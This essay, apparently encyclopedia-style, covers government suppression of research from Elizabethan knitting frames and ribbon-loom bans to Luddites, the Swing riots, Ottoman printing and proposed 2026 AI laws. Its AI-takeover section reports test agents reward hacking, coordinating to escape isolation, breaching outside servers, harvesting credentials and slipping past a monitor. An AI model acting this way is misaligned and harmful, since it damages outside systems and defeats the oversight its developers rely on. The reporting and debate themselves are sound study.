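# Government suppression of research out of fears of AI takeover and job automation

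## What it means for a government to suppress research, and the two fears behind it

A government suppresses research when it deliberately stops or slows work on a technology. States have done this for centuries, to textile machines and printing presses and, more recently, to experiments on viruses. In 2026, members of the United States Congress proposed doing it to the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the argument about AI stems from the fear that it will take people's jobs and the fear that it will escape human control, perhaps permanently.

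"Suppression" is a neutral term when used to compare policies, although in ordinary speech it is an accusation. A government that halts an experiment suppresses research, whether the experiment is deadly or harmless and whether or not halting it is right.

### Limits and instruments

A research restriction limits discovering or building something new. For example, a law might forbid laboratories to train AI systems above some level of ability. A deployment restriction limits releasing, selling or using a technology that already exists. If a city bans driverless taxis from its streets, engineers can still improve them. An input restriction limits what research needs, such as money, chips, electricity or data centres. A county that refuses a permit for a data centre does not forbid any experiments, but it may leave researchers without the computers to run some of them.

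These distinctions are not sharp in practice, since a firm that cannot sell a product loses the income that would have paid for the next one. They still matter, because people can learn what a banned machine does by looking at countries that allow it, but if a ban on research holds, nobody learns what the research would have found.

A ban, the bluntest instrument, makes an activity illegal and attaches a penalty. Withdrawing funds is less conspicuous. The work stays legal, but a laboratory that depends on public grants has to stop or find other funding, while private firms carry on as before. A licensing requirement means nobody may proceed until an official approves. Under de facto licensing, no law requires approval, but developers wait for it anyway. A secrecy order lets research continue but stops the researcher from sharing it, which slows everyone who would have built on the result.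 Export controls stop goods, software or technical knowledge from crossing a border. A moratorium is a temporary halt that lasts until a set date or until a condition is met. In the second case, its length depends largely on who decides whether the condition has been met.

Officials in a hurry tend to use whatever power they already hold. The Democratic congressman Ted Lieu complained that in one recent AI episode Washington had improvised with a "blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", with no options between doing nothing and a shutdown that people felt around the world. He and the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep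 the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill mainly restricts deployment, though the government could impose that restriction unusually quickly.

### The fear of job loss

Machines rarely take over all the tasks in a job at once, but automating some of them can still reduce employment. If an office employs ten clerks to process insurance claims, and new software cuts the labour that each claim needs by 60 per cent, four clerks can do the work of ten. All ten keep their jobs only if the office handles two and a half times as many claims. In general, if a machine cuts the labour per unit of output by a share *s*, output has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to keep employment in that trade the same. Demand for cloth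 may grow that much when its price falls, but the number of insurance claims probably will not.

Total employment can still recover. Customers who pay less for one product spend the savings on others, which creates work for the people who supply them. Companies also hire people to build, sell and repair the machines, and new kinds of work appear. But this doesn't protect the six clerks, because the new jobs may be in another city, require a certificate they lack, or go to people half their age. Workers like these clerks are economic losers, meaning people whose income or assets a new technology reduces, and their loss can be permanent even if national employment recovers.

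*Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), gives rough figures on this for the United States. It projects that the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. It also estimates that about 11 million workers in declining occupations (the range is six to 16 million) may have to change jobs, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of the wage scale, while about 60 per cent of the growing employment could be in the top two-fifths. These projections could be well off, but even with a large error in any of them, many workers would still have to change jobs while the total number of jobs grew.

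So far, employers seem to be hiring fewer people into office careers rather than laying off large numbers of workers. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, compared with about 33.4 million if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the missing jobs to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

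The researchers cautioned that AI may not explain the whole gap, since higher interest rates and the unwinding of heavy pandemic-era hiring could account for part of it. This caution deserves weight because the 1.5 million is measured against an extended trend line, so a different base period would give a different number. The decline also began in the spring of 2023, when few firms were using AI much in their daily work. A comparison between industries is more informative. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings open to beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely moved in the broader economy. Interest rates could also contribute to this difference, if the industries that adopted AI early are also the ones that suffer most when borrowing is expensive.

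Evidence on new graduates also supports this. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Palmer's *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (2026) compared the job market for computer science graduates to that of a major recession.

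Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that AI is destroying enough jobs to justify holding it back. There is no mass unemployment in the economy as a whole. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected it to gain about 90,000, but that the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 per cent because the workforce was shrinking. One economist he quoted interpreted the figures as a shortage of workers. Manufacturing and construction both added jobs, and investment in AI contributed to the gains in manufacturing.

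Employers do not describe a collapse in entry-level hiring either. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarised a Strada Institute for the Future of Work survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46 per cent increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13 per cent cut it. Fortune (2026) reported that the consultancy PwC counted about 11 million early-career postings worldwide in 2025, up from 7.3 million in 2018, although in occupations highly exposed to AI the growth was increasingly in roles that call for judgment.

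The survey counts employers rather than jobs, so deep cuts at a few large firms could outweigh hiring at many small ones. Firms that try AI may also have been growing anyway. Overall, there is a fairly good case that AI harms particular groups, especially young graduates, but still only a weak one that it reduces work across the economy.

### The fear of AI takeover

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control that people cannot reverse. The fear of one starts from how developers build these systems and does not depend on the AI being malicious. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. The system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*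 (2026) includes an old example of a program for a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly without ever finishing the course. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The next step in the argument is that access, money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would tend to acquire them and avoid correction. The last step is that a sufficiently capable system might succeed despite human resistance, perhaps by behaving well until people could no longer stop it. Until recently, critics could reply that all of this was conjecture. But in the summer of 2026, examples of the argument's first steps appeared in the companies' own logs.

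OpenAI was testing how well several unreleased and recent models could break into software. It intended most copies of the models, which it calls agents, to work alone and without internet access. Instead, the agents used a piece of shared internal infrastructure as a message board to pool what they found, reached the internet, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

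As far as OpenAI could reconstruct, the agents were trying to raise their scores. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Most agents had already got a right answer by cheating, but they continued because they had read that the grader would require more. OpenAI's version of the grader did not, so the intrusion gained them nothing. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The detail most relevant to takeover is that some agents drifted away from their own tasks and began to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

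Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins, and a fuller assessment by Anthropic added a fourth. In each, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, a model named Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its written reasoning described the surroundings as simulated, despite plain signs that they were real. When researchers re-ran the episode with clearer signs, the model's reasoning acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it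 attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt that the surroundings were real.

Meta also reported that its models had entered real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and it took unauthorised actions there.

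Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure and in direct response to it, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the hackings when they called for a permanent ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks (Slashdot, *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings*, 2026). They unveiled the legislation on 23 September (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

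Between those dates, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic after four months, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several current employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no similar urgency.

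In their best argument, sceptics accept the facts of the incidents but dispute what they are evidence of. A break-in that engineers discover and stop is far short of control that nobody can reverse. The testers had also switched off the usual safeguards and told the models to break into things. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar blamed a failure of containment that decades-old security practice could have prevented, rather than a new kind of attacker. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argued that neither company's models would have broken in without prompting, and raised the possibility that the disclosures were partly marketing. Anthropic's own findings support the sceptics. In its four cases, it found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt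 to hide. Two newer models took the harmful action in about 30 per cent of simulated re-runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

This is a good reason to reject the incidents as proof of a coming takeover, but a weaker reason for comfort. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and they got past barriers the company had deliberately put up. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled the first security alarm in July did not learn of its significance. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of behaviour this severe, and one kind of monitor it tried afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The two sides disagree about whether people's ability to detect and correct such behaviour will keep up with the models' ability to carry it out, and a year of incidents cannot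 settle that.

### Other motives, and five questions

Governments may also restrict a technology for reasons other than these two fears. They may worry that criminals or terrorists would misuse a tool that works as its makers intended. They may want to keep a military advantage or deny one to a rival state. Established firms may want officials to keep a competitor out. Rulers may see that a technology would weaken their power by helping their subjects organise, travel or read. Scholars call people in that position political losers and have built formal theories around them.

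These motives mix, and the respectable ones get the most publicity. A guild that wants to get rid of a machine can complain that it makes poor cloth. Anthropic's assessment of its break-ins supports a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable general models. The company may be entirely sincere, but a slowdown that applied to all developers could also suit a firm that is already among the leaders. Speeches and preambles are therefore poor evidence of why a government acted. Better evidence is whom the rule exempted, who lobbied for it, and whether officials lifted it once the danger they had named was gone.

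A ban on a loom can be compared with a ban on an algorithm by asking five questions about each. Who feared what, and might the stated fear have been a cover for another motive? Who decided: a monarch, a court, a legislature, an agency, or the researchers themselves under threat of something worse? Did they restrict research, deployment or inputs, and by what means? Did the restriction hold, or did the work move abroad, continue in secret or resume later? What harm did the restriction prevent, what benefits did people go without, and who lost out?

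## Textile machines in Europe: from bans to protection

Clothmaking was one of the largest employers in early modern Europe, and inventors repeatedly built machines that could do the work with fewer people. The best-known story is about William Lee of Calverton, near Nottingham, who in 1589 built a frame that knitted stockings mechanically. Many poor households then earned money from hand knitting. In the usual telling, Elizabeth I saw the machine and refused Lee a patent because it would take away her poor subjects' work and make them beggars. The World Bank repeated the story in its *World Development Report* for 2019. *Why Nations Fail* (2012), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, uses it as an example of a ruler who blocked a machine for fear of unrest.

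The evidence for this story is poor. Conversable Economist's *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019), a blog post, traces the queen's words to a history of the trade that Gravenor Henson published in 1831, more than two centuries after the event. Henson got the story from old stocking makers, one of whom began his apprenticeship in 1711. He was also a trade union leader who wanted the government to regulate the industry and protect living standards, so a queen who put the knitters first suited his argument. Merchants and Mechanics' *Why Nations Fail* (2017), a critique of Acemoglu and Robinson, quotes the historian Joan Thirsk, who wrote that no documentary evidence supports the story and suspected that it garbles what happened.

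Even in Henson's version, jobs are only part of the queen's objection. She also thinks the exclusive right to make stockings for the whole country is too important to give to any one person, and says she might have granted a patent for silk stockings, which few people wore. A patent in 1589 was a monopoly granted as a royal favour. The Crown had granted monopolies on more than a hundred articles, from salt to iron, and Parliament was angry about it.

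Elizabeth's refusal of a patent denied Lee an incentive but did not ban his machine, so he could still use it. He stayed in business in London until 1608, according to *Merchants and Mechanics*, though the Science Museum Group's *William Lee* dates his departure for France to 1603. He died in France in about 1610, and his brother brought frames and operators back to London. If Elizabeth did mean to protect the hand-knitters, her refusal did little to help them, since London had 400 to 500 frames by 1644 and England had 14,000 by 1750.

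### The ribbon loom

Authorities on the Continent banned the ribbon loom, which let one worker weave several ribbons at once and met opposition from ribbon weavers in many towns. Karl Marx listed the main bans in *Capital* (1867). In Leiden, where the loom came into use in 1629, weavers rioted until the town council prohibited it. The States General, the assembly of the Dutch Republic, issued restrictive decrees in 1632 and 1639, then permitted the loom under conditions in 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676. An imperial edict of 1685 forbade it throughout Germany, and Hamburg's senate had one burnt in public. Emperor Charles VI renewed the edict in 1719, and Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765.

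Marx also quoted a story that the mayor of Danzig, fearing unemployment, had the loom's inventor secretly strangled or drowned. Marx took it from the Italian abbé Lancellotti, who said that Anthony Müller had seen the machine in Danzig about fifty years earlier. Wiser Today (2011), a blog that reprints a passage by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, dates the invention to 1579, but Marx gives that as the year Lancellotti wrote. The story is secondhand and its dates conflict, so it is about as poorly attested as Elizabeth's speech.

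The evidence for the edicts themselves is much stronger, but they probably worked less well than their wording suggests, since an emperor would have little reason to renew a ban that everyone obeyed. Weavers were still lobbying in 1720, when an Augsburg printer issued a pamphlet on the looms that sided with the trimmings makers' craft. The Landesarchiv Baden-Württemberg's *Handwerkssachen* preserves it among the papers of the Swabian Circle, a regional body of the Empire, so the dispute had spread well beyond one town.

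Around 1670, weavers in Basel, outside the Empire, reconstructed a loom by the Dutch weaver Emanuel Hoffmann. According to the Historisches Museum Basel, the loom gave them an edge over their French competitors, and cottage weavers in the surrounding countryside operated the machines. The German bans therefore protected weavers from machines in their own towns but not from machine-made ribbons from abroad. A 1765 file in the Landesarchiv Sachsen-Anhalt, *Aufhebung des Verbots über Nutzung der Band- und Schnurmühlen*, pairs the lifting of a ribbon-loom ban with a prohibition on buying foreign goods for domestic consumption, which suggests that officials had come to see imports as the greater danger.

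### How a guild could stop a machine

People who make ribbon by hand cannot compete with a machine that makes the same ribbon more cheaply, so they have to oppose it outside the market. Mokyr, in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, described resistance to new techniques as usually working through non-market processes. A craft guild, an association of the masters in one trade in one town, was well equipped for this kind of resistance.

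Town rules typically gave guild members a monopoly on their trade, so an outsider with a machine could not legally open a workshop. A member who used one could be expelled and lose the right to practise the trade. Guild officers could enter workshops, inspect the goods and seize any that broke the rules. The rules often prescribed methods as well as quality, so a new method could be an offence even when the product was sound. Many guilds also limited how many looms or apprentices a master could keep, which made it hard to earn back the price of an expensive machine.

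When these powers were not enough, the masters went to the town council. Some of them often sat on it, and the other councillors had reason to listen because idle workers might riot or need poor relief. The council could turn the guild's complaint into an ordinance backed by fines, confiscation and prison. Wiser Today describes such a campaign in Nuremberg in 1561 against Hans Spaichi, a coppersmith who had improved the lathe. The council first rewarded Spaichi. It then made him promise not to sell the lathe outside his own craft, offered to buy it if he would suppress it, and finally threatened to imprison anyone who sold one. Mokyr believed the guild of red-metal turners was behind this.

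None of these powers extended beyond the guild's territory, so a local ban protected hand workers only while machine-made goods from elsewhere, including transport, cost more than handmade ones. Suppose a yard of ribbon costs ten pence to weave by hand and six by machine. If transport from a neighbouring town that allows the machine costs five pence, the imported ribbon sells for eleven, and the ban protects the weavers. If a better road or canal cuts transport to two pence, the imported ribbon sells for eight, and the guild loses its customers despite the ban. A guild in trouble could ask a higher authority to ban the machine in the neighbouring towns too. An edict covering all of Germany did this for the ribbon weavers, at least on paper.

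Desmet, Greif and Parente (2017), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, built a theory of industrialisation on this kind of competition. In their model, industrialisation depends on how strongly the territories of different guilds compete, because competition removes the gain from resisting new technology. They argued that market size alone cannot explain why England industrialised nearly two centuries before China, although economists had often argued that factories appear once a market is large enough to repay their fixed costs. When fitted to historical data on the two countries, the model reproduced roughly when each industrialised.

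An earlier study by Desmet and Parente, which they summarised on the economics research site VoxEU, used records of craft guilds in 55 Italian cities from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century. As markets grew, guilds first became more common and later declined. Desmet and Parente reasoned that no machine is worth blocking in a small market, while in a large one the profits from adopting it are high enough to overcome resistance. They also cited Lille, where the textile guilds relaxed their training rules in the late seventeenth century because non-guild weavers in the Flemish countryside were underselling them.

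This evidence supports the argument but doesn't settle it. The Italian figures count guilds, not machines that guilds blocked, and several Italian rulers abolished guilds by decree in the eighteenth century, which would produce a late decline even without competition. Reproducing two dates that were already known is also not a hard test for a model. But the ribbon loom and Britain both fit the theory well. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation*, pointed out that Britain had no internal tariffs, unlike France before the Revolution, and had good coastal shipping and improving roads and canals. A British town that kept a machine out could expect its neighbours' goods to arrive quickly.

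### Parliament changes sides

In 1551 England's Parliament banned gig mills, machines that raised the nap on woollen cloth with a turning cylinder of teasels, work that skilled men otherwise did by hand. The stated reason was that the mills damaged the cloth, but the ban also suited the men the machine would replace. Enforcement was uneven, and by the eighteenth century clothiers in Gloucestershire were using such mills widely, often arguing that theirs were not the kind the statute banned.

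The statute became important again when finishing machines spread in the 1790s. The cloth finishers, or croppers, raised money for lawyers and asked magistrates and Parliament to enforce it. Parliament instead suspended it along with the other old woollen statutes in 1803, and renewed the suspension each year until it repealed them in 1809.

By then it had been strengthening the protection of machines for decades. An Act of 1769 made destroying a mill a capital felony, and in 1788 Parliament made breaking stocking frames punishable by transportation to a penal colony. In 1811, bands of framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing frames at night in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The movement spread to the croppers of Yorkshire and the weavers of Lancashire. Early in 1812 Parliament passed the Frame-Breaking Act, which made destroying a stocking frame punishable by death,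 and the authorities hanged dozens of Luddites, according to Atlas Obscura. The historian Eric Hobsbawm put the number of troops sent against them at 12,000, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808.

Mokyr described Parliament as generally friendly to innovation and willing to back the industrialists with force. The usual explanation is that its members were rich and few workers could vote. Merchants and Mechanics notes that even after the Reform Act of 1832, only about one man in seven could vote. But these facts can't by themselves explain why Parliament went from banning machines to protecting them, since the Parliament that banned the gig mill was no more democratic.

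The machines had become more valuable to Britain's rulers. By 1812 the country was at war with France and textile exports were a major source of its wealth. Banning the machines would have handed the trade to foreigners. Lancashire magistrates had already resolved, after riots in 1779, that destroying the machines in Britain would only move them to other countries. Competition between towns had undone the guilds in the same way. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey made such competition central to *The Technology Trap* (2019), which argues that for most of history rulers had little to gain from labour-saving machines and much to fear from angry workers, so they often sided with the workers. In his account, Britain's government switched sides once merchants and manufacturers had gained political influence and foreign competition had made blocking the machines costly.

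Mokyr gives more weight to ideas, especially the Enlightenment belief in progress through useful knowledge. Both could be right, but Frey's account better explains the timing of the switch. It also fits the fact that, when owners and inventors wanted different things, Parliament favoured the owners of machines more consistently than it favoured new machines. In 1775 Parliament extended James Watt's steam-engine patent for 25 years, and Watt's firm then used the patent to make a rival inventor, Jonathan Hornblower, abandon a new type of engine. Parliament also banned exports of textile machinery for decades.

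Britain could also refuse the workers' demands with less risk of unrest. Mokyr cites Greif and Iyigun, who credit the Old Poor Law, under which each parish supported its poor, with helping to keep order and prevent riots. The balance of power between government and workers may have been different in France. In *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, Horn (2005) criticised heroic accounts of industrialisation for overlooking that workers' resistance was a real barrier to mechanisation.

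### What the machine-breakers wanted

Frey and Mokyr treat the riots mainly as resistance by people whose skills the new machines made worthless. Some earlier historians doubt that the machines were always the target. Nottinghamshire's Luddites earned their living on the stocking frames they smashed, and Lee's design for the frame was by then more than two hundred years old. They objected to hosiers who lowered rates, hired people without a proper apprenticeship and sold cheap stockings cut from wide pieces of cloth. They often broke these hosiers' frames and spared others nearby. Hobsbawm called such tactics "collective bargaining by riot", a way to put pressure on employers when trade unions were illegal.

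E. P. Thompson and Adrian Randall stressed workers' belief that law and custom entitled them to a fair price and a recognised trade, and that Parliament was breaking this bargain by repealing the old statutes. Mokyr summarises Randall's argument that the factory replaced a "moral economy" with impersonal relations. He adds an economist's version of the loss, which is that weavers at home could choose how many hours to work, while factory hands had to take the hours on offer. He writes that economists have tended to dismiss the resistance as rent-seeking, an attempt to keep an income that depends on keeping others out.

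The Yorkshire croppers attacked gig mills and shearing frames because these machines did their work, so Frey's description suits them better than Hobsbawm's. Hobsbawm's suits Nottinghamshire better, because the wage dispute came first there. The difference matters for judging Parliament, because a dispute over rates and apprenticeships can be remedied without banning a machine. Parliament moved away from any such remedy, and in 1813 and 1814 it also repealed the Elizabethan rules on wages and apprenticeship.

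### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Researchers can measure how much machines contributed to a later wave of unrest. Farm labourers in southern and eastern England spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain from its husks with hand flails, which provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine multiplied output per worker by about five, and a water-powered one by ten. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began attacking the machines in the name of another invented leader, Captain Swing. More than 3,000 incidents, including arson and looting, followed across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the Crown commuted.

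In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) asked whether threshing machines caused the riots or were only present where riots broke out for other reasons. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, found 549, and added the machines listed in agricultural surveys. They matched these to records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of the parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with one.

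This comparison could understate or overstate the machines' effect on riots, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else about a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict where machines were adopted. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to sow on lighter soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to their labourers' mood. These parishes also had fewer riots. Using only the differences in adoption predicted by soil, Caprettini and Voth estimated that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots between 1830 and 1832, compared with an average of 0.3 riots per parish.

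That estimate is surprisingly large, and incomplete records probably inflate it. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. Each recorded machine may therefore represent many unrecorded ones. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, the estimate would be roughly 0.7 riots per actual machine, which is still a strong effect.

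The method also assumes that soil influenced riots only through the machines. Caprettini and Voth found no link between soil and unrest in the decades before 1830, which supports this assumption, but the check is rather weak because they could identify only 679 earlier incidents. The result also held when they compared parishes within the same region. Overall, the study is good evidence that losing work to a machine drove people to riot, and that a government had reason to fear unrest from mechanisation.

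In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers had other places to look for work, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. These comparisons do not use the soil method, so they are only suggestive, but they fit how Voth described the riots for the American Economic Association. He compared the riots to a wildfire and put more emphasis on why the forest was dry than on who threw the match.

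The riots may have slowed the adoption of machines that Parliament had refused to restrict. The 2017 version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported in its abstract that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where people had rioted. The abstract of the published article omits this finding, so it deserves less weight than the study's other findings.

### What happened to the displaced

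Handloom weavers were the largest group that British policy left unprotected. Their numbers grew after machines began to spin yarn cheaply, because for some decades there was plenty of yarn and no good power loom to weave it. Duncan Bythell put the number of cotton handloom weavers alone at 200,000 to 250,000. In 1834 a parliamentary committee estimated that at least 800,000 people depended wholly on the loom. The weavers' earnings collapsed as power looms spread after 1820.

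Historians disagree about how long the weavers' misery lasted. Hobsbawm wrote that they "starved progressively" while trying to compete with the machines. Bythell argued that many of them wove only part-time and that the trade disappeared remarkably quickly and easily. John Lyons, whose work Mokyr also discusses, found real hardship but mostly within one generation, since the weavers' children found jobs in a growing economy. Mokyr argues that if the trade vanished as fast as Bythell says, a whole generation had no time to adapt.

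Other groups and places did worse. The small wool producers of Gloucestershire, Wiltshire and Somerset could not survive mechanisation, and the region lost much of its industry. The framework knitters stayed in their trade, became poorer, and by the 1830s had put their children to work in it. A witness told a royal commission in 1833 that he could recognise a stocking maker by his pale, thin appearance. Workers in general waited a long time for their share of the gains. Frey cites Robert Allen's estimate that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by about 12 per cent.

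## Ottoman printing and Habsburg railways: rulers who feared losing control

By 1812 Britain's rulers had decided that machines made them stronger. The Ottoman sultans and the Habsburg emperor Francis I are usually said to have concluded the opposite about inventions that threatened no army and few jobs. The sultans supposedly banned printing, and Francis supposedly kept railways out of Austria. Printing presses and locomotives already worked elsewhere, so these rulers could restrict only their deployment, not the research behind them.

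### Edicts that nobody has found

According to the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 on pain of death, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traced this story to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, a Franciscan priest. Thevet wrote that in 1483 Bayezid had forbidden the Turks to use printed books, and that Selim had confirmed the order. Later versions gave the date as 1485 and the offence as printing itself.

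Thevet gave no source. He had spent time in Istanbul around 1549, but Blair (2023), a historian of the book who taught Schwartz, notes that he knew no Arabic and was sued for publishing another man's work without credit. Nobody has found either edict, but that alone proves little because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, according to a 1916 article cited in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010).

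The circumstances are stronger evidence against a general ban. Leber, in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, notes that Bayezid received a printed geography book as a gift from Florence in 1483. Ten years later, Jewish refugees from Spain opened a press in his capital, and their first book praised him by name. Jewish printers published about 280 titles there during the sixteenth century. However, they printed in Hebrew letters, so this does not rule out a narrower ban on printing in Arabic script, which Muslims used for both Arabic and Turkish.

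Schwartz found evidence for only two of the decrees that historians had cited as bans, and neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two Italian merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because people were breaking open their shipments. The other decree, from 1727, permitted a press. Schwartz argues that the story of the ban lasted because Europeans could cite it as proof of Ottoman backwardness, and Ottoman reformers could use it to present the arrival of printing as the start of a modern age.

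Schwartz's case against the edicts is strong, but a restriction on Arabic type is harder to dismiss. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, who visited Istanbul in the 1540s, wrote that Jewish printers were not allowed to print in Turkish or Arabic. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, cites the Jewish book collector Jacob Roman, who in 1634 was planning a book partly in Arabic and intended to set that part in Hebrew letters because the Turks did not want Arabic type. Roman is a better witness than Belon because he was making a practical decision and had no obvious reason to make the Turks look backward. After reviewing much of this evidence, the blogger Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, concluded that a ban existed in practice, whether or not a sultan ever wrote it down.

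Count Marsigli, who knew the language and had been an Ottoman prisoner of war, denied that printing was prohibited. In *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025), Sabev describes block-printed tax receipts in Arabic script from the 1690s, made either for the government or as forgeries. The evidence fits official disapproval, which printers understood and mostly respected, better than a legal ban.

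### The licence of 1727

Ibrahim Müteferrika was a Transylvanian convert to Islam who worked for the Ottoman court and had been printing maps since about 1719. In 1726 he and Mehmed Said, an official who had seen French libraries and presses on an embassy to Paris, began printing a dictionary without permission. Copyists and some clergy objected. César de Saussure, a contemporary, wrote that the calligraphers complained to the grand vizier and almost rioted.

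Müteferrika responded with a treatise on the benefits of printing, in which he promised to leave religious works alone. Sixteen senior religious officials endorsed it, and the grand mufti issued a favourable legal opinion. In the summer of 1727 Sultan Ahmed III licensed the two men to print dictionaries and books on subjects such as history, medicine and astronomy. The licence excluded religious law, commentary on the Qur'an, the traditions of the Prophet and theology. It also appointed four scholars as proofreaders.

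Coşgel and colleagues see the decree as the end of a major restriction, and cite its promise that printing would be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden". But the whole decree is in this florid style, so the phrase is weak evidence. Sabev knows of no earlier case in which the Ottoman government gave a press permission to operate, and non-Muslim printers seem to have worked without permission. Müteferrika reproduced the licence in his first book, and Schwartz interprets this as advertising. Müteferrika may have wanted the sultan's approval mainly to reassure customers and silence critics.

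### What a sultan might lose by allowing books

The economists Coşgel and colleagues accept that the sultans banned printing in Arabic script. They argue that the sultans did so because printing would have made taxes harder to collect, even though it would also have made the empire richer and given them more to tax.

Subjects pay taxes more willingly when they believe their ruler has a right to collect them. Ottoman religious scholars encouraged this belief in sermons and legal opinions. One famous chief jurisconsult, the empire's highest religious official, ruled that a tithe could lawfully take up to half of a crop. The scholars' authority depended on teaching by word of mouth, from master to student. If people could learn from cheap books instead, the scholars' support would be worth less to the sultan.

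Suppose a country produces 100 and its ruler collects 20 per cent as tax. Printing raises output to 140, but it weakens the clergy so much that he can collect only 13 per cent. His subjects are much better off, but his revenue falls from 20 to about 18, so he bans the press.

In the formal model, *θ* measures how productively society uses the technology, from 1 (not at all) to a maximum of *θ\**. Output is *S*₀*θ*, and the ruler collects a share *β*₀e^(*γθ*), where *γ* is negative if the technology undermines his legitimacy. His revenue, *β*₀*S*₀*θ*e^(*γθ*), rises with *θ* only while 1 + *γθ* is positive. He therefore allows every use if *γ* is above −1/*θ\** and bans the technology if *γ* is below −1. Between those values, he allows uses only up to *θ* = −1/*γ*. For example, if full use would double output (*θ\** = 2) and *γ* is −0.8, he stops at *θ* = 1.25 and his country gets a quarter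 of the possible gain.

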